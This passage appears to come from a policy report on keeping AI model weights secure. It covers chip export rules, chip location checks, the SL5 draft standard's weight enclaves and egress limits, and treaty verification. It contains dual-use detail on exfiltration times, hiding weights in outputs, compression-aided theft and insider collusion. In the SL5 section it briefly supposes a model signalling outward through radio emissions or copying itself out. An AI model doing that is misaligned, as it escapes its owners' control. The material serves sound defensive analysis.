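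In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for sending NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. The National Law Review article lists nine certifications attached to these sales. They include a narrower limit on copies, which relies on cloud companies' promises not to transfer weights trained on the chips.

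The November rule's main purpose was to restrict chip rentals. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in other countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

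The new rule regulates remote computing services by controlling the chips they run on. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the duty can arise after delivery. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that received its chips legally needs permission if it later takes on such customers above the threshold.

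The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so Model M needs at least 13 of them, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. A company below the limit could therefore rent enough chips to run about 46 copies of Model M. The rule makes it harder to train a large model or serve millions of people, but it hardly affects someone who wants to run one stolen copy.

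It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently assuming it lacked that power.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Even with 4E091 repealed, the Commerce Department can still restrict models by sending a letter to a single company. On 12 June 2026 it wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released just days earlier. According to the National Law Review article, the letter required an export licence before Anthropic could make either model available to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and Anthropic had to suspend access. The department reportedly relied on its powers over military and intelligence uses.

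A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but in July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

The article describes a control on who could use the models and mentions no limit on where Anthropic kept the weights. The letter may also have restricted some transfers of copies, since giving a foreign company the files would presumably have counted as making the model available. Commerce never published the letter, so outsiders can't check its wording. On the available evidence, it did not move any copies or require Anthropic to store them in a particular country.

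Nationality was the test, so a letter like this one would forbid the remote use that Model M's placement rule allows.

Anthropic could comply quickly because its customers had access to the models but no copies of the weights. If foreign operators had held readable copies, Anthropic would have needed their cooperation, and an order to an American company would not have bound all of them. But President Macron of France warned in June that a sudden American shutdown would hurt both the economies that rely on these models and the companies that sell them. Customers who fear another letter have a reason to choose models whose weights they can download, because no government can later withdraw those copies.

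### Hosting in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a good test of how the United States protects models abroad, because it wants to host many American chips but is not one of the 18 allied destinations. Under the 2025 rule, the United States would normally have denied an Emirati company a licence for covered weights, but an American company could have stored them in the UAE if the building met the security requirements.

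The current published safeguards concern the chips. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. The Bureau had published a separate UAE rule in July. According to the National Law Review article, that rule acknowledged the decision not to enforce the 2025 controls on chips but did not address the controls on weights.

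Preapproval means that the US government has accepted the company receiving the chips, but it sets no rules for how that company stores weights, who may enter the building, or who can log in remotely. With the 2025 security requirements gone, the owner of Model M would have to put those rules in its own contract and find a way to check that the company follows them.

### How a chip can show where it is

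Chips are easier to keep track of than weights because nobody can duplicate one by copying a file. A location check combines the signed statements used in attestation with the timing tests used on cloud servers:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip, where software cannot read it, and records which chip has which key.
2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its own clock.
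3. The chip signs the number and returns it.
4. The landmark checks the signature and stops the clock. Each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km.
5. Other landmarks can repeat the test to narrow down the area.

A relay in the permitted country cannot answer for a chip that has moved, because it does not have the key.

How precise the check must be depends on how far the landmark is from mainland China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan in southern China, so an answer that reaches a landmark in Singapore within 19 ms shows that the chip is not in mainland China. That leaves plenty of time for signing and for indirect cables. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so an answer would have to reach a landmark there within about 1.3 ms to rule out mainland China. If signing took 1 ms of that, the chip would have to be within about 30 km of the landmark,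 even with a straight cable.

Unlike a file, a chip can be in only one place, so a valid answer from country A also proves that the chip is not in country B, unless somebody has extracted its key. Because the manufacturer knows how many chips it has sold, it can also notice when one stops answering, and the exporter can then ask to see the chip. The chip may only be broken or switched off, though, and a chip in an isolated facility could not answer at all unless the facility contained a landmark server.

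Chips also move far more slowly than files. Smugglers need at least several hours to disconnect a rack of servers and fly it to another country, so a daily check would expose the move within about a day.

In a Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this type of check on NVIDIA's H100. A demonstration shows that the parts work together, but accuracy depends on the landmarks. A check with an error of about 300 km, like GeoFINDR's without nearby landmarks, could still distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not a chip in Hanoi from one in China.

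NVIDIA has software called Fleet Intelligence for monitoring groups of its chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), MIT Technology Review asked the company about it in October while reporting on chip tracking. Monitoring software that an operator installs can help an honest company find a misplaced server, but a smuggler could choose not to install it. A check meant to catch smugglers therefore has to treat a missing report as a warning.

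### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is a response to chip smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An earlier case involved shipments through Thailand and Malaysia.

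The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. If the bill becomes law, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern, as far as is practicable with the methods available when the law passes.

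The committee's text lets the department choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip as options. Elsewhere in this field, attestation provides evidence from hardware, but a company attestation is only a firm's statement about where its chips are. If the department accepted such statements alone, the law would rely on unverified claims, like a node label that someone typed in.

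In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a dishonest company could prepare for the "periodic" audits the Act calls for, and argues for random or short-notice visits. She writes that she has no legal experience, but her argument for surprise does not require any. Daily location checks would also leave a company less time to prepare than an annual visit.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to include it, with minimal changes, in the final version of the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century.

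### Back doors, privacy and accuracy

NVIDIA summed up its position on such proposals as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. A hostile government or criminal could learn to use either as a weapon, and foreign customers might avoid chips that had one.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, replies that the bill cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That clause answers the objection about kill switches, although it does not forbid a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. The strength of the objection about back doors depends on the design. Software that can also read the chip's memory or accept remote commands would be much riskier than a function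 that only signs random numbers, which gives an attacker little to exploit.

Customers may also worry that the checks will reveal information about their business. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that signals from chips can protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. Timing measurements support part of this claim, since a measurement from a landmark in Singapore shows only that a chip is within some distance, not what work it is doing. But a complete record of how many chips each company has, and roughly where, would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. Whoever runs the landmarks would need to protect that record and delete old results.

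The industry has given two different answers on the accuracy and feasibility of location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America. Foster has an interest in the bill, but the physics and the demonstration on H100s make his account plausible for checks that identify which country a chip is in.

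Resisting a determined state is much harder. In the RAND-led working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that states could get round verification features built into chips until researchers make substantial progress. The paper covers checking what chips are used for, which is harder than locating them, but a stolen signing key would defeat both kinds of check. They recommend combining such features with separate monitoring devices and sources such as whistleblowers. They also warn about abuse and suggest requiring approval from several parties before anyone uses a feature that can enforce a rule.

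Supporters see a commercial benefit in location checks, because a government that can tell when chips leave Malaysia has less reason to restrict sales there. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument about verifying how buyers use exported chips. The benefit depends on the government relaxing its limits, and the November rule instead added Malaysia to the countries to which exports need a licence.

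### What chip checks can do for Model M

Suppose country A is the United States, country B is China, and Model M is a closed American model above the 2025 threshold. The rules and the location checks would deal with different events:

| Event | 2025 weights control, if enforced | Export rules in December 2026 | Would chip location checks reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American owner puts a copy in Brazil | Allowed in a secure building | No rule specific to weights | No |
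| A thief carries the weights to China on a disk | Forbidden without a licence | No rule specific to weights, though the theft is still a crime | No |
| A Chinese company runs its copy on 2,000 H100s rented in Malaysia | Licence for the weights, probably refused | Licence needed for the chips | No, since the chips have not moved |
| Smugglers take 16 H100s from Malaysia to China and run the model there | Licence for the weights, probably refused | Licence needed for the chips | Yes, if the chips have a working check |

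The location checks would reveal only smuggled chips. They help limit where people can run Model M at scale, but they cannot restrict where anyone stores its weights, because a disk that costs less than $100 can hold the whole file and has no AI chip to locate.

An ordinary server with more than 1 TB of memory can run Model M without AI chips, but slowly. If the server reads its memory at 500 GB per second and the model uses every parameter, each word takes at least two seconds. Thirteen H100s can read the same weights in about 23 milliseconds and answer many users at once. The server might be fast enough for somebody who wants to study the model or ask it a few dangerous questions, but it would be too slow for a company with a million customers.

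The bill would cover advanced chips exported after the requirement takes effect, so someone in China could also avoid the checks by using chips that arrived earlier or chips made by Chinese companies. In addition, one copy of Model M needs only 16 chips, while Baker and colleagues design their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

The owner could use these checks to do more than the bill would require. The bill would not make a chip stop working in the wrong country, so m3 could keep running Model M after a move to B until somebody acted on the report. If m3's chips could sign timed challenges, the owner could release the key only when they answered quickly enough, and m3 would not get the key the next time it restarted after the move. This would still depend on the weights having stayed encrypted everywhere else.

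## Keeping weights inside one building: the SL5 draft standard and RAND's design

Location checks can find a smuggled chip but not a stolen copy of the weights, and testing the known copies of a model can't show that no others exist. An owner can reduce the need to search for stray copies by keeping the weights in one building from the start and controlling everything that leaves it. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for such buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a stricter design for data centres that only run finished models.

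### The adversary, and the status of the draft

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest on a scale RAND introduced in 2024. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the scale. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders. A system at level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the institutions with the strongest hacking abilities.

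Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft standard, compare such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Their main example of a target is an AI company that has nearly automated its own research. Such a company may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept a network that customers cannot reach.

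The document is a draft, version 0.1, and no company has to follow it. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and influencing chip designs. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The contributors include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, former security chiefs of Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The acknowledgements say that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Work on the next version is under way, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. NIST, the US standards body, is also at an early stage with its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial public draft from July that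 analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations.

### Inside a weight enclave

The draft describes two layers of protection. The outer layer is an air-gapped network, cut off from the internet. It can link several sites, including offices, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

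That network contains weight enclaves, the only places where machines can access the protected weights directly. Training, running and studying the model all happen there. Each enclave has to be in a single facility. The draft sets no rule about countries, so Model M's owner would have to add its own requirement that every enclave be in country A. The owner would also have to restrict the offices, because staff in an approved office in country B could use the model remotely.

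Only code that staff have tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write programs there interactively. A researcher who wants to run an experiment on Model M has to write the code elsewhere, get it tested and signed, and then send it in. Experiments that an AI model designs and runs take place in restricted environments outside the enclaves. The draft also calls for the accelerators themselves to reject unsigned code, though current chips do not meet its hardware requirements.

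The physical rules come largely from US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and the rules forbid wireless devices. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorised person in. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort. Operations on the weights also need approval from two people.

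Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the draft requires shielded racks for machines that handle protected weights, in addition to shielding around the room. The racks should weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model might deliberately vary these signals to communicate with the outside. They treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although this version of the draft has no measures specific to that threat.

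### Moving a copy to another building

The draft bans direct network links between enclaves. Data too large for an enclave's outgoing data limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. If Model M's owner put copies m1, m2 and m3 in three enclaves, two of them would probably have to arrive on such media.

CockroachDB would automatically copy data onto a falsely labelled machine. Under the SL5 draft, a mistaken entry in a list of machines can't cause a transfer by itself, because somebody has to decide to make the transfer, two people have to approve it, and a person has to carry the disk.

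The draft requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for these journeys but leaves the details open. Model M's owner could send the disk without its key, and release the key only after the receiving enclave confirms that the disk has arrived intact. Anyone who stole the disk on the way would then get only an encrypted file. The disk is still an extra copy, and it could be forgotten in a safe, so the owner should keep a record of it from the time it is written until it is destroyed.

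The rules cover copying within an enclave in less detail. Machines there can exchange weights over fast internal connections, so three copies can become ten without anything crossing the boundary. An enclave can therefore enforce the rule about where weights are kept much better than the limit of three copies.

### How long Model M takes to leak

An egress limit is a cap, enforced in hardware, on how much data can leave an enclave in a given time. An intruder who gained control of the enclave's computers could change a limit set in software, but could not make a physically slow line faster. The limit also works when nobody has noticed the theft. The shortest time a thief needs is:

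> time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes / limit in bits per second

Model M's 1 TB file is 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief using the whole line would take to send the file out, and how much text the same line could carry. The text figures assume 17 bits per token, an upper bound used in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026).

| Limit per second | Whole file | File compressed to half its size | Text the line can carry |
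|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 46 days | 59,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years | 15 months | 5,900 tokens per second |
| 10 kilobits | 25 years | 13 years | 590 tokens per second |

A person reads roughly five tokens a second, so even the 100-kilobit line could keep more than 1,000 people reading continuously.

The method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The draft states this assumption and says an owner needs other controls if it does not hold. The method fails for small models, since a 10 GB file could leave through the 1-megabit line in about 22 hours. It also fails for a large public service. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues say hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of an inference provider's data centres each day, while a 1-megabit line carries less than 11 GB a day.

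The draft does not set a figure for the limit, but an owner can calculate one from how long the model will be worth stealing. If Model M will be valuable for three years and a thief could compress it to half its size, the limit should be about 42 kilobits per second. An owner with three enclaves would have to divide that limit among them, allowing 14 kilobits per second each, because a thief with access to all three could take a third of the file from each.

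The assumption about compression should be made carefully, because a thief may accept a less capable model to get a smaller file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that strong compression makes theft easier and suggests additional limits on transfers between a data centre's internal systems.

A partial theft is worth much less than a complete one. After a year at 100 kilobits per second, a thief would have about 39 per cent of the uncompressed file, which is not enough to run the model. If the owner then replaced Model M with a newly trained model, the thief would have to start again to get the new one.

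Anthropic already uses a weaker form of egress limit. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures that the company introduced in 2025 for its more capable models. These measures mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, so they are not evidence that an egress limit would stop the adversary in the SL5 draft.

### Sending less, and checking what is sent

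Making the answers smaller lets the owner tighten the limit without losing useful answers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning, combining results inside the enclave and sending only what the recipient needs.

Compression can reduce the traffic further. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then encoded the result using another model's predictions of likely words. This cut the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. If Model M's answers shrank as much, a 30-kilobit line could carry the same answers as a 1-megabit line. At that speed, the whole file would take about 8.5 years to leave instead of 93 days.

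They also tested a method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, which a large model answers. An identical small model inside the enclave can generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to cross the boundary. In tests with Claude Haiku as the small model and the more capable Claude Opus as the large one, this closed 7 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between them, depending on the benchmark.

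Much of that gain seems to come from the small model thinking for longer. The researchers repeated the test with Haiku answering its own questions. On school mathematics problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, Haiku solved 19 per cent with its own answers and 23 per cent with answers from Opus. On harder competition problems, it did better with its own answers. The method is promising for some tasks, but an owner could not rely on it to replace full answers.

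A thief who controls the serving software can still hide pieces of the weights in smaller answers, for example through the choice of words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose a way to detect this. A language model chooses each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can use the same seed to work out which words the model should have chosen. Small differences between machines can change a few words without any tampering, so the server measures how unlikely each mismatch is.

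In their test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited a thief to hiding data in less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. They calculate that at a busy provider, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the same percentage applied to Model M behind a 1-megabit limit, the theft would take more than 50 years. Nobody has tested the check on a model that large, and it works only if the thief does not control the trusted server.

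### What an egress limit does not stop

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold all of Model M, and the network limit does not stop someone from carrying the card out of the building. Guards, locked doors and the rule that nobody is alone with the machines protect against this. Since the draft allows large transfers on disks, staff also need a way to tell approved disks from unapproved ones.

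The limit also does not stop people from learning from the model's answers. At 100 kilobits per second, a year's output comes to about 186 billion tokens, which could help someone train an imitation of Model M without taking any weights. The draft therefore treats outputs as protected assets. Answers that leave an enclave go into the air-gapped network, so a thief must also get them out of that network.

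Knowledge of how to build a model is harder to confine than its weights. In a report on protecting research methods, RAND points out that an organisation can centralise its weights, while the insights behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee who leaves with a good understanding of the training method might help a competitor build a similar model, which could defeat the purpose of Model M's placement rule without breaking it.

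### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND proposes facilities that run trained models and do nothing else. They are meant to reach Security Level 5 and protect the weights, the algorithms and users' data against the most advanced states. The design relies on three methods:

- **Partitioning** divides the system into separate parts with tightly controlled connections, so that breaking into one part does not give access to the rest.
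- **Data diodes** are links that physically carry data in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back.
- **Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. RAND applies it to the protocols that connect the parts of the system and to other critical components.

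Suppose Model M ran in such a facility. Prompts would enter through one diode and answers leave through another. An attacker who sent a harmful prompt could not get a reply over the incoming link, and nobody could send commands into the facility over the outgoing one. But a diode controls only the direction of data, so the outgoing one could carry weights as readily as answers. The owner would still need an egress limit on that link.

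Formal verification is stronger than ordinary testing because it covers every case in the specification, not only the cases somebody tried. It is practical only for fairly simple systems, which is one reason to leave out every feature the facility doesn't need. It can't correct a specification that omits something important, and somebody still has to check that the builders followed the design.

RAND acknowledges that the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would make them unsuitable for most uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its software every day and serves millions of customers could not easily work this way.

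RAND says that organisations could build these facilities today with proven technologies, whereas the SL5 draft calls for accelerators that may not be available in time. This may be partly because RAND's facilities would run finished models on fixed software, while the draft also covers training and research, where the code keeps changing. RAND's claim still needs a practical test, and RAND's own next step is detailed design and prototyping.

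### Fewer copies and slower training

Confining the weights to one building makes access to the model less reliable. If the building that holds the only enclave is out of service for 1 per cent of the year, Model M is unavailable for three or four days. Three enclaves would rarely all fail at once, but each one needs its own guards, shielded racks and vetted staff, and gives thieves another place to attack.

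Recovery is slower too. When a machine fails in an ordinary cloud, software can load the weights onto another machine within minutes. If an entire enclave fails, the owner may need people to approve a disk, carry it to another approved building and load it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centres that train the most advanced models. Keeping the weights in fewer places increases that concentration, so a fire or sabotage can do more damage.

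Training across several sites may be impossible under the draft. When machines train a model together, they repeatedly exchange updates, usually every few seconds or minutes. For Model M, one full update at two bytes per parameter would be 2 TB, and sending it out through a 1-megabit-per-second line would take 185 days.

A courier who delivered the same update every day would move data 185 times as fast as that line, but still far too slowly for ordinary training. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The sites could work separately during the day and combine their progress at night. The draft leaves open whether a leading model could be trained this way.

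The authors ask for evidence on whether long-distance lines can be safe from attacks by states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and might relax the rule if someone shows that they can. The answer matters commercially because a company that cannot find enough electricity for a very large data centre in one place may want to spread its training over several sites.

### Confinement as a way to verify a treaty

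Confinement could also help two countries verify a treaty on how models are used, and Scher and Thiergart found confinement the most promising option. Thiergart also co-wrote the SL5 draft, which relies on measures similar to those in their report.

Confinement would have to start in the data centre where the model was trained, because inspectors who arrive later cannot tell whether somebody has already made a copy. Once confinement has started, inspectors can concentrate on what leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping AI data centres away from military sites and ordinary computing, so that inspections reveal fewer unrelated secrets.

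Limits on data transfer could help with a second kind of agreement, a ban on large training runs. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection is fast enough to send text answers to questions, but too slow for the chips to exchange the updates needed to join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the owner's code.

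The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds a way to check what the chips are doing. The data centre commits to a record of its work, and inspectors choose random parts of the record and rerun that work on several different trusted computers. Air-gapping and physical monitoring make it harder to run undeclared work or leak data. Training across data centres is difficult here as well. A reply in the paper's online discussion calls it a "tricky edge case" because the links between sites carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure.

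The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special verification hardware. The report's conclusion is encouraging because the report makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but it depends on governments paying for the equipment and admitting inspectors.

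Admitting foreign inspectors conflicts with the SL5 draft, which tries to keep foreign states out. As a compromise, inspectors from country B could monitor only the boundary, where they could count the cables, test the egress limit and watch the doors without approaching the machines that hold Model M. They would still need some assurance that there was no hidden exit, such as a tunnel or an undeclared cable, so both sides would probably have to agree on inspections during construction.

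### When the operator is also the owner

In the earlier cases, the owner of Model M had to guard against an operator with different interests. An AI company that builds its own enclave is both owner and operator, so it has no reason to mislabel its machines or steal a copy to sell. The main danger comes instead from the people it trusts to run the enclave, who sign the code, approve the disks and maintain the device that limits outgoing data. A foreign state may find it easier to bribe or threaten one of them than to defeat the equipment.

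The rule of two makes this harder. Suppose a company has 200 people with the highest clearance and each has a 1 per cent chance of working for an adversary. Both members of a randomly chosen pair would be compromised about once in 10,000 times. But there is a 60 per cent chance that at least two of the 200 are compromised, and they could try to arrange a shift together. Rotating the pairs at random prevents much of this collusion.

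In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose background checks modelled on those for US government clearances, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs and new checks every 13 months. A private company can use only the records it is legally allowed to see, and it has no intelligence service to tell it that an employee has met a foreign agent. They therefore ask whether private vetting can ever be good enough, or whether governments have to help.

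Current practice is further from that standard. The policy behind Anthropic's 2025 measures, quoted in the critical post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covered basic insider risk but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The adversary in the SL5 draft would try to recruit such people.

A company that runs its own enclave also loses an independent check. Under the draft, its own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building. The draft asks whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. A manager under pressure to finish a training run could accept a higher egress limit, and there would be no outside owner to object.

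Legal orders are also harder to resist in this arrangement. Unlike an outside operator with no decryption key, a company that owns Model M and runs the enclave has the key, the building and the staff, so a court in country A could order it to use them. Under a treaty, country A's government might itself want to remove a copy secretly with the company's help, and guards employed by the company would offer country B little protection against that.
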